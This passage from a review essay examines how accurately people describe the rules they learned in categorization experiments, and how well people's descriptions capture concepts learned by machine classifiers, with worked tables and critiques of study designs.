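Swapping the keys made both groups slower and less accurate. Remembering the digits did not reliably slow the group with new stripe widths, but it slowed the group with new angles by more than 100 milliseconds, even though their discs were easier.

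If the students had been automatically applying the verbal rule "shallow is A", it should have worked as well for a new shallow angle as for a familiar one. Kovacs and Ashby concluded that the students had instead formed an automatic link between the practised angles and a hand movement. With unfamiliar angles, the students had to go back to the rule, which kept them accurate but required attention. The digit task always came first, so the novelty of the angles may have contributed to the delay. But the delay was still about 100 milliseconds near the end of the 200 trials.

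In the second experiment, 31 students practised sorting striped discs into categories A and B at home for 20 days. On most days, discs with very narrow or very wide stripes were A, and those in between were B. On every third day, the half with wider stripes were A and the half with narrower stripes were B, so some discs changed category. The students knew which kind of day it was, but on the usual days they were still slower and less accurate with the discs that changed category than with those that didn't.

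Kovacs and Ashby argued that this would not happen if the students were automatically applying that day's rule. The students might instead have mixed up the two rules, which would cause mistakes on the same discs. Roeder and Ashby had found no such difference in 2016 when people alternated between rules about different features, but two rules about the same feature may be easier to confuse. In 431 of the 434 ordinary sessions, the model that best fitted the students' answers was based on the correct kind of rule. A researcher who looked only at this result would have had no reason to suspect a habit.

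The experiments measured speed and accuracy, not what people said, so any conclusions about verbal reports are inferred. Suppose a student says "shallow stripes are A" on the first day and again two weeks later. The first report may describe how the student is reaching each answer. The second still predicts the answers, but it may no longer describe how the student reaches them. It would help someone else reproduce the answers, but it would be a poor reply to a question about what the student was thinking.

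Kovacs and Ashby stress that people can still access the rule after their responses become automatic. The student's second report would therefore be based on knowledge of a rule they had used, unlike a reason invented on the spot. COVIS predicts poor reports mainly for categories learned through the implicit system, but these results suggest that a report can also become out of date for a category first learned through a verbal rule.

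### Rule learners and memorisers

People also differ in whether they look for a rule. *Evidence for rule versus exemplar learning strategies as stable individual differences* describes tasks by Little and McDaniel that people could learn either by finding a rule or by memorising each item. Nobody told them to look for a rule. In one task, they sorted pairs of shapes, and the category depended on how the two shapes were related. In another, they sorted strings of letters, and the last letter showed the category.

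Little and McDaniel could not distinguish these strategies using the practice trials, so they added new items on which the strategies would lead to different answers. Suppose category A strings end in K and category B strings end in P. A new string might look almost identical to a practised A string but end in P. Someone who had learned the rule would call it B, but someone who had memorised the strings would probably call it A.

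People who said they had learned a rule tended to classify the new items by it, and those who said they had memorised the original items tended to classify the new ones by their resemblance to those. This supports the view that people have some insight into their own strategies, because the new items provided a check on the reports that did not depend on how well people had learned the task. However, the result shows only that people's reports matched their broad approach, not that they could describe it in detail.

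The 2025 study tested whether the same people tend to look for rules across different tasks. Participants completed five learning tasks and three tests of working memory. Their results on the learning tasks suggested that people have a general tendency either to look for rules or to memorise examples. This tendency was unrelated to working memory, so memorisers were not simply people who could not hold enough information in mind to find the rule.

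Earlier work also suggests that people who look for rules learn differently from people who memorise. In an experiment by Goldwater and colleagues, people who looked for rules found a relationship between parts of the items when successive items usually came from the same category. When the categories alternated more often, they tended to learn the colour pattern instead. Memorisers learned the colours in both cases. This makes sense if people looking for rules compare each item with the ones before it and memorisers do not.

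However, the 2025 study cites research in which some people changed strategy during a task, depending on how well their current one was working. "I memorised them" could therefore describe someone's first hundred trials accurately but the next hundred poorly.

Little and McDaniel's participants may have given more accurate accounts than Allen's because they were reporting something they had set out to do. People who decide to memorise a list of strings know that they decided to. Allen's participants had decided to follow a rule, and most did not think of the remembered animals when explaining their mistakes. The two findings are compatible, since someone who correctly reports learning a rule may still hesitate over a new item that resembles an old one from the other category. Researchers could test whether this happens by timing the rule learners' correct answers to misleading and helpful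 items, then asking whether they had noticed any resemblance.

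## How the way of asking changes the accuracy of the report

Most people in Allen's experiments did not mention the earlier animals when he asked why they had made a mistake. They might have answered differently if he had worded the question another way or asked it at another time.

### Reporting a thought and explaining an action

Ericsson and Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*, argued that people report what they are attending to more reliably than the reasons for what they do. They distinguished reports by how much extra thinking each requires. Someone doing a sum can say the digits aloud with almost no extra effort. Describing a line they are picturing takes longer because they have to find words for it, but this should not change what they do next. Giving a reason for each action may require them to work out something they would not otherwise have thought about, and this can change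 how they do the task.

Two experiments illustrate the difference between asking people to think aloud and asking them to give reasons. In 1973, Karpf had 40 people think aloud while they worked out which feature, such as size or colour, distinguished the correct letter in each pair. They solved about as many problems as 20 people who worked in silence, but took about 50% longer. In 1962, Gagné and Smith asked people to give a reason for every move in the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which players move discs between pegs. They needed fewer moves than people who gave no reasons, and did better on a harder version afterwards. A later study found the same benefit when people stated their reasons silently, so the benefit seems to have come from looking for reasons rather than from speaking.

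Ericsson and Simon were especially wary of general questions at the end of a long session, such as "How did you do these tasks?" A person who has sorted 600 lines and answers "I went by length" may be recalling a rule they used throughout, generalising from a few lines they remember, imagining how they would sort another line, or saying how they think lines ought to be sorted. The researcher cannot tell which from the answer alone. It is safer to ask about a particular occasion. For example, one interviewer asked pilots returning from combat to think of a time when they had felt disoriented and to describe what they had seen, heard or felt.

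The wording of a question also affects how much the answer proves. People can say yes to "Did you use length?" whether or not they used it. Naming length in answer to "Which features did you use?" is better evidence that they did, and mentioning it without being asked about features at all is better still. Preferring uncued answers is hard to reconcile with Newell and Shanks's sensitivity criterion, which favours giving people cues.

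*A comparison of concurrent and retrospective verbal protocol analysis* (2000) tested the advice about timing by collecting reports either during a decision or after it. People who reported during the decision said more and revealed more of the steps that led to their choice. This is a good reason to ask during the decision when the aim is to follow someone's thinking, although a longer report is not necessarily more accurate.

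### Stating a rule on every trial

Researchers can ask people to state a rule each time they sort an item. In 1962, William Verplanck used this method and reported that people often put a card in one category after stating a rule that would have put it in the other. Dulany and a colleague repeated the experiment and found that nearly half the cards were ambiguous, so many of these contradictions arose because people interpreted a card differently from the experimenter.

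Hislop (1967), in *Verbal Control and the Descriptive Completeness of Rules in Concept-Identification Tasks*, used clearer cards, which showed cartoon animals. A card belonged to category B if at least two of its animals were of the same species. Thirty-one students pressed a button for A or B as fast as they could, heard whether they were right, and then stated the rule they had used. The rule they stated matched the button they pressed 98% of the time.

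This is weaker evidence of self-insight than it looks, because a person who has already pressed A can easily find a rule that gives A. Hislop therefore calculated how well each rule would have sorted the whole set. For example, "Dogs are in category A" gives the right answer for only 41 of the 100 cards if every card without a dog goes in B. Among the 22 students who learned to sort well, the clearest rules predicted an accuracy of 59% during learning, but the students were right on 72% of those trials. They must have been responding to something that their rules left out. They might have chosen an answer first and then found a rule to fit it, or something on the card might have suggested which rule to use.

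A second experiment tested whether people would give more accurate reports if they stated the rule first. Thirty students sorted 60 pairs of cards and chose one rule for each pair from a list of five. Half the students chose the rule before seeing the pair, and the other half chose it after sorting the pair.

| | Rule first | Cards first | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers that contradicted the chosen rule | 4.7% | 22.7% | – |
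| Cards sorted correctly, out of 120 | 62.7 | 71.0 | 60 |
| Correct rule chosen, out of 60 | 11.7 | 13.3 | 12 |

Students who chose the rule first gave reports that matched their behaviour much better, but they sorted no better than chance. Those who sorted first did somewhat better than chance, though they were no more likely to pick the correct rule. Asking for the rule first seems to have made the reports accurate by getting people to do what they had just said they would do. A researcher who looked only at how well the reports matched behaviour might conclude that people have good self-insight in this task, when the question had made them use a strategy that was easy to report.

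Hislop deliberately made following rules unrewarding. He told the students that the correct rule might change, although it never did, and he called the correct rule wrong 40% of the time they chose it. Stating a rule first might do no harm in a task with accurate feedback. Some of the contradictions in the other group may have arisen because no rule on the list fitted both of a student's hurried answers. Every student had to choose rules at some point, so the experiment cannot show how people would have sorted if nobody had asked them for a rule.

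### Open questions, instructions, ratings and recognition

Most categorization studies ask participants an open question at the end about how they classified the items. Edmunds and colleagues did this in their first experiment. In their second, they asked participants for instructions that someone else could follow to copy their responses, hoping for clearer descriptions.

A larger share of people described a strategy in the second experiment. Roughly a quarter of the people who learned the rule-based category in the first experiment reported no strategy, compared with three of the 40 people in the second. But the two coders' agreement about which strategy a person had reported fell from 0.81 to 0.60, mainly because they had different ideas of how someone might describe a conjunction.

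The new question does not seem to have made the reports much more accurate either. Among people who reported a strategy and whose answers best fitted a conjunction, 10 of 14 (71%) clearly described a conjunction in the first experiment and 22 of 30 (73%) did in the second. The overall match improved mainly because more people had learned the conjunction. The second experiment also used an easier category and kept the lines on the screen for longer, so this comparison cannot isolate the effect of the wording.

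More specific questions have produced more accurate reports in some other tasks, as when people rated each card in the weather task or judges picked out their own policies from a set. But in both cases the researcher had supplied part of the answer by listing the cards or writing out the policies.

### A guided interview before the reason

Another approach is to help people remember a choice before they explain it. Petitmengin, Remillieux and colleagues tried this in a choice-blindness experiment with swapped photographs (*A gap in Nisbett and Wilson's findings?*, 2013).

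Thirty students in France chose between pairs of women's faces. After most swaps, the experimenter showed the student the wrong picture and immediately asked the reason for the choice, as in the original study. After one swap per student, the experimenter put the picture face down and interviewed the student for 17 to 45 minutes. The experimenter asked the student to return to the moment of choosing, picture the faces again, and describe what they had looked at and in what order. The interview never included the question "why", because it tends to make people justify a choice instead of describing it. The student then turned the picture over.

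| | After the interview (25 swaps) | Without the interview (48 swaps) |
|---|---|---|
| Noticed on seeing the picture | 8 (32%) | 5 (10%) |
| Identified only in later questioning | 12 (48%) | 11 (23%) |
| Never identified | 5 (20%) | 32 (67%) |

(The paper gives totals of 24 and 46 elsewhere.)

Overall, students detected 80% of the swaps after an interview and 33% without one. But the interview may have made students suspicious as well as improving their memory, since half an hour of questions about a face-down picture strongly suggests that something is odd about it. The interviewer also knew the picture was the wrong one and could have revealed this through tone or expression.

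Petitmengin and colleagues replied that the recordings contain no suggestions about what the faces looked like. They thought it made no sense to guard against an interviewer's silent wish for detection, because the interview was meant to help people discover the truth. This answer is unconvincing, since a student who picks up on that wish could become suspicious without remembering anything. They also noted that students did not get better at detecting swaps as the session went on, as they might have if an interview had made them suspicious. But the researchers stopped the session whenever someone noticed a swap immediately, so the later trials included fewer of the most alert students.

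The later identifications are the least reliable. Some came after the experimenter had explained the trick, and one example of how students identified a swapped picture was "This was when you asked me a lot of questions". A student could say that just by guessing that the long interview had a purpose. The interviews all seem to have been about swapped pictures, so we can't tell how often students would have wrongly claimed a swap after an interview about the right one. The immediate detections avoid most of this problem, and they were still three times as common after an interview.

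Even if the interview improved memory, a student who correctly remembers that the chosen woman had short hair may still be wrong that the hair was the reason for the choice. Petitmengin and colleagues took the high rate of detection as evidence that the students' descriptions of their choices were reliable too. The descriptions were fuller, at about 2,900 words on average compared with 208. Researchers could test the accuracy of such descriptions by using the same interview after a long series of choices and comparing the answers with weights fitted to those choices.

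### How a question can change the strategy

Describing something can also make people worse at recognising it, an effect called *verbal overshadowing*. In 1990, Jonathan Schooler and Tonya Engstler-Schooler showed people a video of a bank robbery. Some later spent five minutes describing the robber's face, while others did an unrelated task. When then shown a line-up, 38% of those who had described the robber identified him, compared with 64% of the others.

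In 2014, a large group of laboratories repeated the experiment with two schedules. People who described the robber straight after the video were only 4 percentage points less likely to identify him than people who had not described him. When they wrote the description 20 minutes later, just before the line-up, the difference was 16 points. The effect is real, but smaller than the original study suggested, and it depends heavily on timing.

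Describing something does not always make it harder to recognise later. Ericsson and Simon cite a study in which people who described pictures of scenes later recognised them much better, and Petitmengin's students talked about a face for at least 17 minutes without apparently becoming worse at recognising it. Those students had to keep picturing the face, whereas someone who writes a description may start to rely on the words instead of the memory, and the words may leave out what made the face distinctive.

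Asking for a rule could also change how a learner classifies. Suppose a learner sorts lines fairly well by their overall look, and a researcher asks for the rule after every tenth line. The learner says "long ones are A", because length is easy to name. On the next line, the learner checks the length, partly because they have just said that it matters and partly because they expect to be asked again. After a few more questions, "long ones are A" may accurately describe a strategy that the learner would not otherwise have used. Ericsson and Simon warned that people can take a question as a hint about what is important, and that they may change how they work so that they have something to report.

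A question can interfere with discovering a rule even if it doesn't mention strategy. In recent work, people who had to estimate how well they had learned something (a judgment of learning) were less likely to discover a relational rule, which is a rule about how the parts of an item are related. Someone who keeps checking whether they know each item may have less attention left for comparing it with the others.

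### What a careful questioner would do

A careful researcher would ask one group no questions until the task was over, as Karpf did with his silent participants. If people questioned during the task sorted differently from this group, the questions probably changed their strategy. The groups could use different strategies and still be equally accurate, so the comparison should also include response times and items on which likely strategies give different answers.

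With everyone else, the questioner would ask about a particular item soon after the person has seen it. "What did you notice about that line?" is a better first question than "What is your rule?" Open questions should come before ratings or a list of policies, because people cannot forget the features once a researcher has named them. The list should also include a feature that could not have affected the answers, to show how readily people claim an influence when someone suggests one. An interviewer who helps people remember should not know which answer would support the hypothesis, and some of the interviews should be about choices that nobody has tampered with.

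Researchers can wait until the end to ask people to write instructions for a partner, since this requires them to summarise. Any test of how well people classify new items should come before the instructions, because otherwise some people may classify the items by the rule they have just written down.

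## Studies that ask people to describe what a machine has learned

Researchers have to infer what human learners are doing from their answers, but they can run a machine on new inputs and see what it does. This should make it easier to check whether someone has described the machine correctly. Many studies nevertheless score people's descriptions without using the machine.

In an experiment with 200 volunteers, Baer and colleagues wrote the classification rule themselves and presented its results as an AI's decisions. Using their own rule instead of a real model removed any doubt about what the supposed AI had learned.

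### Predicting an AI's decisions and describing its rule

Each curve began as a random walk, a line of 200 points that drifts up and down by chance. Baer and colleagues then added either a peak (class A) or a valley (class B) to 30 neighbouring points at a random place. The random walk itself produced peaks and valleys of about the same size, so people could not easily tell from the curve alone which one had been added. The highlighting showed them where to look, but not whether the answer was A or B.

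The researchers chose curves because earlier studies had mostly used photographs. Someone who sees a photograph of a dog can guess that an AI will call it a dog, even if they have learned nothing from an explanation.

Participants predicted the AI's decision for 20 training curves and saw the right answer after each. They then predicted its decisions for 20 test curves, still with highlighting but without feedback. For one group, the highlighting was centred on the added peak or valley. For the other three groups, the researchers shifted it sideways so that only 85%, 70% or 55% of it overlapped with the right place.

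After the test, participants wrote descriptions of the AI's pattern, which two coders sorted into three categories. They counted a description as correct if it mentioned localised peaks or troughs, and as incorrect if it named something else, such as the curve's overall trend. The third category, "none", was for people who reported no pattern or described only the highlighting, such as one that said the AI "focused on the hot areas". The coders initially agreed on 173 of the 200 descriptions and settled the rest by discussion.

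| Overlap of highlighting | People | Average accuracy on test curves | Correct description | Incorrect description | None |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51 | 69.0% | 14 | 31 | 6 |
| 85% | 51 | 62.5% | 17 | 25 | 9 |
| 70% | 50 | 54.4% | 4 | 37 | 9 |
| 55% | 48 | 52.5% | 2 | 33 | 13 |

The two measures broadly agree across groups. People with more accurate highlighting predicted better and were much more likely to describe the rule. Accuracy was clearly lower with 70% or 55% overlap than with 100%, but the difference between the top two groups was inconclusive.

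The agreement is weaker for individuals. These are the results for the 51 people whose highlighting was fully accurate:

| Description | Predicted at least 16 of 20 curves | Predicted fewer than 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 12 | 2 |
| Incorrect | 9 | 22 |
| None | 2 | 4 |

Nearly everyone who described the rule could use it to predict. Another eleven people predicted well without describing it, and luck does not explain their success. Someone guessing has about a 0.6% chance of getting 16 or more right, so we would expect fewer than one such score if all 51 people had guessed.

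With 85% overlap, the opposite mismatch also occurred. Seventeen people described the rule correctly, but only eight of them predicted at least 16 curves.

### What counted as a correct description

The coders compared each stated rule with the correct rule, not with the person's own predictions. The nine people who predicted well but described the rule incorrectly may therefore have described their own strategies accurately. For example, someone might have answered A whenever the highlighted part of the curve was higher than the rest, which would often have worked because adding a peak raises that part of the curve. If they had written that the AI "looks at how high the line is", a coder might have marked the description incorrect even though it fairly described their own strategy.

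Shifting the highlighting made this problem worse. The shifted highlighting could cover a slope next to the added peak, and a person who described the slope would be accurately reporting what they were shown. Baer and colleagues acknowledge this but still count such descriptions as incorrect, because in practice people use explanations to find out what drives a model's decisions.

The coding could also be too generous. A brief mention of "peaks" could count as correct even if the person did not say that a peak meant class A or that only one particular peak mattered. Baer and colleagues think this may partly explain why some people described the rule correctly but predicted poorly. The random walk could partly hide the added peak or valley, so even someone who applied the rule perfectly might have made mistakes. The cutoff matters too, since someone who predicted 15 curves correctly counts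 as a poor predictor.

Applying each person's description to the 20 test curves would help separate these explanations, because an accurate description of their strategy should reproduce even their mistakes. Baer and colleagues have published their data and the code for generating the curves, so other researchers could try this with the more specific descriptions.

People's ratings of their own understanding were less informative than their descriptions. In the group with 70% overlap, 40% of participants agreed that they understood how the AI worked, as did 37% in the group with 55% overlap, although both groups predicted only slightly better than chance. In the group with fully accurate highlighting, 59% agreed. The correlations between test accuracy and five ratings of the explanations ranged from 0.28 to 0.43 in that group and were mostly close to zero in the others, so researchers have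 little reason to skip the test when people say they understand.

### Learnability and describability

Laina, Fong and Vedaldi (2020), in *Quantifying Learnability and Describability of Visual Concepts Emerging in Representation Learning*, judged descriptions using two tests that have right answers. Earlier researchers had often shown people images that a network grouped together and asked them to name what the images had in common. Laina and colleagues objected that this is subjective, because nobody can verify that a name is the most accurate one.

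One study used two systems, SeLa and MoCo, which had learned from photographs without human labels. It used each system to sort the photographs into 3,000 groups. Some groups matched familiar categories, but others had no obvious name.

In the test of learnability, a person sees ten photographs from a group and then two new ones, only one of which belongs to the group. The person picks the one that belongs. Learnability is the average accuracy over many such choices:

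learnability = E[z = h(X, x_z, x_1−z)]

Here X is the set of ten examples, x_0 is the new photograph from the group, and x_1 is the new photograph from outside it. A coin toss sets z to 0 or 1, which determines the order of the two new photographs. The person's answer, h, is a guess at z. The expression in brackets is 1 if the guess is right and 0 if it is wrong, and E is the average over photographs, coin tosses and people.

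To measure describability, the researchers replace the examples with a short description, D:

describability = E[z = h(D, x_z, x_1−z)]

Guessing gives a score of 0.5 on either measure. Describability is a version of the test in which an untrained partner classifies items using someone else's description. An answer is correct if it matches the machine's grouping.

The difficulty depends on how the wrong photograph is chosen. Laina and colleagues took it either at random from outside the group or from the most similar other group, which they found by comparing the average features of the photographs in each group. They also sorted the groups by *purity*, which measures how far the photographs in a group share one label in ImageNet, a large collection of images labelled by people. A purity of 1 means that they all have the same label. The table shows results for groups of low, medium and high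 purity, with ten groups in each row.

| System and purity | Learnability, random wrong photograph | Learnability, similar wrong photograph | Describability, written by people | Describability, written automatically |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SeLa, 0.3–0.4 | 71.8% | 55.3% | 84.2% | 78.7% |
| SeLa, 0.5–0.6 | 97.2% | 71.8% | 94.3% | 94.5% |
| SeLa, 0.9–1.0 | 98.8% | 72.2% | 98.8% | 97.3% |
| MoCo, 0.3–0.4 | 89.8% | 56.8% | 78.3% | 83.7% |
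| MoCo, 0.5–0.6 | 96.5% | 62.5% | 96.5% | 92.7% |
| MoCo, 0.9–1.0 | 99.2% | 74.8% | 98.5% | 97.3% |

With random wrong photographs, learnability was above 90% in 12 of the 14 sets of groups. With similar ones, it ranged from about 55% to 75%, which means that people knew the answer about 10% to 50% of the time, if we assume they guessed whenever they didn't know it.

People had therefore usually learned the general subject of a group but not its boundary. For example, SeLa put indoor volleyball and beach volleyball in separate groups. Someone who has learned only "volleyball" can easily reject a photograph of a candle, but has to guess between a photograph of indoor volleyball and one of beach volleyball. The low scores were also partly due to the groups themselves. The systems had three times as many groups as ImageNet has labels, and Laina and colleagues suspect that they often split a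 natural category into pieces that differed little.

The describability scores call for the same caution, because the main results give one score for each set of groups without separating random wrong photographs from similar ones. The scores are so high that the wrong photographs were probably random. If so, a description such as "volleyball" could score nearly 100% without distinguishing the group from similar groups.

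Another of their tests suggests that many descriptions conveyed a group's subject without the details that defined the group. They used a search engine to find ten images for each automatic description of a SeLa group, then checked how SeLa classified them. When they paired each image with one found for a different group, SeLa rated the right image as the better fit 91% of the time. But it put only 7.9% of the images in the exact group described. That is still far better than the one in 3,000 expected by chance, and the search engine may have caused some of the failures.

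Describability was usually a little lower than learnability, but for the least pure SeLa groups, people did better with a description than with ten examples. Laina and colleagues explain that people can learn what to look for from a phrase such as "low quality photo" when the examples leave it unclear. For the least pure MoCo groups, people did better with the examples, so the examples conveyed something that the descriptions missed.

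These results don't measure how well people can describe what they themselves have learned. The people who learned from examples never described what they had learned, and the descriptions were read by a different group. A learner who scored 97% might have given a poor description, or a better one than the researchers used. To find out, researchers would have to ask the learners for descriptions and give those to new readers.

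### Agreement between people and closeness to a name

Despite such criticisms, researchers still ask people to label machine-learned concepts. *When concept-based XAI is imprecise* (Müller, 2025) lists verbal labels, ratings and task performance as the main ways to test whether people understand these concepts. Müller had 33 people label the explanations of a simulated AI that judged whether scenes near railway tracks were dangerous. Each explanation was a set of image snippets, and the labels were used to check whether participants had noticed what people in the snippets were doing and how close they were to the tracks. This use of labels is reasonable because it treats them as evidence of what participants saw.

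Other studies use participants' descriptions to score an explanation. In *ConEx*, Elisha, Barkan and colleagues (2026) tested a method that highlights the parts of an image matching a concept such as "yellow beak". Their 58 participants used one or two words to describe each concept they recognised. The researchers converted these words into vectors, lists of numbers that are similar for words used in similar contexts, and calculated how closely the vectors matched. If the method is good, different people should describe the same concept in similar words and different concepts in different words.

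| Method | Similarity between people describing the same concept | Similarity between descriptions of different concepts |
|---|---|---|
| ConEx | 0.52 | 0.28 |
| MCD, an earlier method | 0.47 | 0.39 |
| ACE, an earlier method | 0.41 | 0.34 |

ConEx did best on both measures, but neither measures how well people's descriptions match the image classifier. People can agree with each other and still be wrong about the cause, as Nisbett and Bellows found when readers and observers gave similar accounts of what made a job applicant likeable. Vectors of this kind are also often similar for opposites, such as "long" and "short", so two people who disagree could appear to agree.

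Elisha and colleagues tested whether the concepts mattered to the classifier by revealing or hiding the relevant parts of an image and measuring how the prediction changed. But this tested the highlighted regions, not the words people used to describe them. If the classifier responded to yellow beaks and everyone wrote "beak", the descriptions would agree perfectly and hiding the beak would change the prediction, but nobody would have mentioned the colour.

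*VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) presents a method for generating pictures intended to show what part of a network responds to. In one part of a study with 58 volunteers, people saw nine such pictures and gave each a word or short description. The researchers scored how close each answer was in meaning to the hidden name of the class, such as "espresso". The typical score for VITAL's pictures was more than 0.2 higher than for those made by two other methods.

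The class name is what engineers trained the network to recognise, which may differ from what the network relies on. Görgün and colleagues found that the network's "pineapple" class depended on parts that responded to collections of fruit. A person who wrote "bowl of fruit" might have described the network better than one who wrote "pineapple", but would have scored lower. VITAL also builds its pictures so that the network processes them similarly to real photographs of the class, so people may recognise the object whether or not the network relies on the features they recognise it by.

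Most of the systems tested classified nearly all of VITAL's pictures correctly. This is a useful check on the pictures but not on the descriptions. The scoring method also works only for parts of the network that have a name. For parts without one, the researchers showed people images that strongly activated the part and asked them to rate how well the generated picture matched those images.

An older study, *Explaining in Style* (2021), came closer to linking participants' words with the model. It introduced StylEx, a method that changes one feature of an image at a time to see which changes affect a classifier. Participants watched animations of a feature changing and described the most prominent change in one to four words. For the feature with the largest effect on a classifier of perceived age, everyone used the word "glasses". For all but one of the features that StylEx found, all the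 descriptions of a given feature had a word in common.

In a separate test, the researchers found that changing up to ten of these features reversed the age classifier's decision for 94% of images. For a classifier of cats and dogs, the figure was 25%. So the changes people described could affect the age classifier. The agreement scores for ConEx cannot establish this kind of effect. But the animation might have altered something less obvious along with the glasses. Participants also only had to describe the change in the picture, not say whether glasses made the classifier's answer older or younger.

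Researchers often apply a stricter test when a language model writes the description. *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (Feldhus and Kopf, 2025) reviews studies in which one model describes what a small part of another model responds to, such as "legal clauses". In the most common test, a model reads only the description and predicts how strongly that part will respond to each word or word fragment in a text. The researchers compare these predictions with the real responses.

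In a 2023 study of an older language model, only about 1,000 of 307,200 descriptions scored at least 0.8 out of 1 on this test. Feldhus and Kopf warn that the score also depends on the model making the predictions, which may be good at spotting patterns even when the description is poor. Researchers could use the same test for descriptions written by people, and compare their scores with those of an empty or irrelevant description to see how much the descriptions contributed.

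### Teaching chess concepts that have no name

A description cannbe compared with a class name if the machine has learned a concept that people have never named. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for such concepts in AlphaZero, a program that mastered chess by playing against itself. They searched its internal representations for possible concepts and kept those that another AI could learn and that contained information missing from human games.

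Schut and colleagues used puzzles to teach AlphaZero's chess concepts to four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, without having to put the concepts into words. The grandmasters first tried some puzzles, then studied examples with AlphaZero's solutions, and finally tried new puzzles. Schut and colleagues measured learning by how often they chose AlphaZero's move, and all four improved.

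This score compares people's moves directly with the machine's. A player can do well without being able to explain the concept, which would count as a failure in a study that asked for a description. But a player can also choose AlphaZero's move for a reason other than the concept. The grandmasters' comments show that players sometimes mentioned AlphaZero's move and then chose another. They get the same score as players who never considered it.

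Schut and colleagues call the study preliminary. It had only four players, so some of their improvement could have come from practice with this kind of puzzle or from small differences in the puzzles' difficulty. The results also don't show how well the players could have explained what they had learned. Researchers could test this by giving a player's explanation to another grandmaster who had not seen AlphaZero's solutions and checking whether it helped with new puzzles.

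## What a verbal report can show about whether a person understands a machine's concept

Schut and colleagues scored people's chess moves, while Elisha and colleagues scored their verbal descriptions. A researcher who asks people to describe a concept can treat a correct description as necessary for understanding, as proof of it, or as one piece of evidence for it. This choice can change whether a large share of learners are judged to understand the concept.

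### Who can classify and who can state the rule

In a hypothetical example, a model sorts photographs of birds into groups A and B, putting a photograph in A if there is water behind the bird. A hundred people who do not know this rule study examples, classify new photographs and then describe what they think the rule is.

| | Stated the rule | Did not state it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classified well | 36 | 24 | 60 |
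| Classified badly | 8 | 32 | 40 |
| Total | 44 | 56 | 100 |

Twenty-four of the 60 people who can classify fail if the researcher requires a correct statement. If the statement is the only test, 44 people pass, including eight who cannot classify.

The statement is still useful evidence. Before reading any descriptions, the researcher knows only that 60% of the learners classify well. Of those who state the rule, 82% (36 of 44) classify well, compared with 43% (24 of 56) of those who do not, so failing to state the rule is fairly weak evidence about whether someone can use it. Baer and colleagues found a similar pattern among people whose highlighting was fully accurate.

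These percentages also depend on how many people learned the task. Suppose that only 20 of the 100 could classify well, and that good and poor classifiers stated the rule at the same rates as before (60% and 20%). Then 12 of the 20 good classifiers and 16 of the other 80 people would state it, so only 43% of the correct descriptions would come from good classifiers.

The eight people who state the rule but classify badly may have heard it from someone else, or worked it out only when the researcher asked. They may also know that water matters but be unable to spot it in a blurred photograph, just as a medical student can define a heart murmur without being able to hear one. Similarly, *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder* (2021) notes that someone can pass an exam by memorising a textbook and then fail to solve related problems.

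The 24 who classify well without stating the rule are an equally mixed group. Some may recognise the photographs by their overall look, while others may have accurately described a different rule that usually gives the same answers.

### Photographs on which the rules disagree

One such rule is "A means waterbirds". It gives the same answer as the model whenever a duck is on a pond or a sparrow is in a tree. If it does so for 90% of the photographs, a learner who follows it perfectly will score 90% without noticing the background. Someone who knows the correct rule but makes a mistake on one photograph in ten will get the same score.

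A short test can be even more misleading. With 20 photographs chosen at random, there is a 12% chance that the two rules agree on all of them, in which case the learner who goes by the kind of bird gets full marks.

The remedy is to test people on photographs for which the rules give different answers. The model puts a duck on grass in B and a sparrow in front of a lake in A, while the waterbird rule puts the duck in A and the sparrow in B. The table shows the average scores we would expect.

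| How the learner classifies | Score on 100 ordinary photographs | Score on 20 photographs on which the rules disagree |
|---|---|---|
| By the background, with a slip on one in ten | 90 | 18 |
| By the kind of bird, with no slips | 90 | 0 |
| By guessing | 50 | 10 |

A score of zero is informative because a guesser would get about half right. The test should include equal numbers of ducks on grass and sparrows by lakes, or someone who always gives the same answer could score very well.

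To build such a test, the researcher has to know which wrong rules people might follow, and the learners' descriptions are a good source of these. If several learners write "ducks and gulls", the researcher can add ducks on grass to the test. The descriptions are useful for this even if they don't accurately report anyone's strategy.

*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) gives a formal version of this idea. Let f* be the correct interpretation of a concept, and let F be the set of interpretations that people hold. A *keystone* is a minimal set of questions on which no interpretation in F except f* gives all the right answers. Suppose A means water, and people only ever think it means water, waterbirds or a blue background. Two photographs are then enough. A correct answer about a duck on grass rules out waterbirds, and a correct answer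 about a sparrow against a blue sky rules out a blue background. In practice the researcher would need more than two photographs, because people make slips.

The method works only if F is known. Teachers have seen many pupils misunderstand what a haiku is, for example by thinking the middle line has eight syllables. Nobody has that experience with a concept a machine has just learned, so a learner might pass the test using a rule the researcher never considered.

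Mancoridis and colleagues also count a clear definition as a common keystone for people. This is reasonable for a haiku, since anyone who can count syllables can apply the definition, but less so when people have to see something subtle to apply the rule. A correct definition was not a reliable sign of understanding in the language models they tested, which dated from 2024 and early 2025. Those models defined 94% of the concepts correctly but misclassified more than a quarter of the examples of concepts they had defined.

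Researchers have an advantage when the concept belongs to a machine, because they can edit a photograph to move a duck from a pond to a lawn and see whether the model's answer changes. The edit may also change the answer by making the photograph look odd, so real photographs of ducks on lawns are better if there are enough of them.

Choosing the wrong one of two rules harms a person's predictions only if the rules disagree on some photograph the model receives. This can happen because people often use models on data that differ from the examples they learned from. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) discusses this problem for labels that researchers give to parts of a language model. A label can accurately predict when a part will be active because it names something that usually occurs alongside the real cause, and then fail when the data change.

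For the same reason, the description "ducks and gulls" could earn a high describability score even though the model ignores the bird.

One way to check a description independently is to change the supposed cause. Šekrst and Geld recount an experiment in which researchers asked a language model for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. When the researchers replaced an internal signal that seemed to represent Texas with one for California, the model answered "Sacramento" instead of "Austin". If the description had been wrong, the answer would probably not have changed in that way.

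### Several people giving the same description

If three learners independently describe group A as "waterbirds", how strongly their agreement suggests they are right depends on the kinds of mistakes people make. Suppose each person has a 60% chance of describing the rule correctly, and all three give the same description.

| What happens when people are wrong | Chance that the shared description is correct |
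|---|---|
| Each picks one of four wrong descriptions at random | 98% |
| Each gives the same wrong description | 77% |
| All three are always right together or wrong together | 60% |

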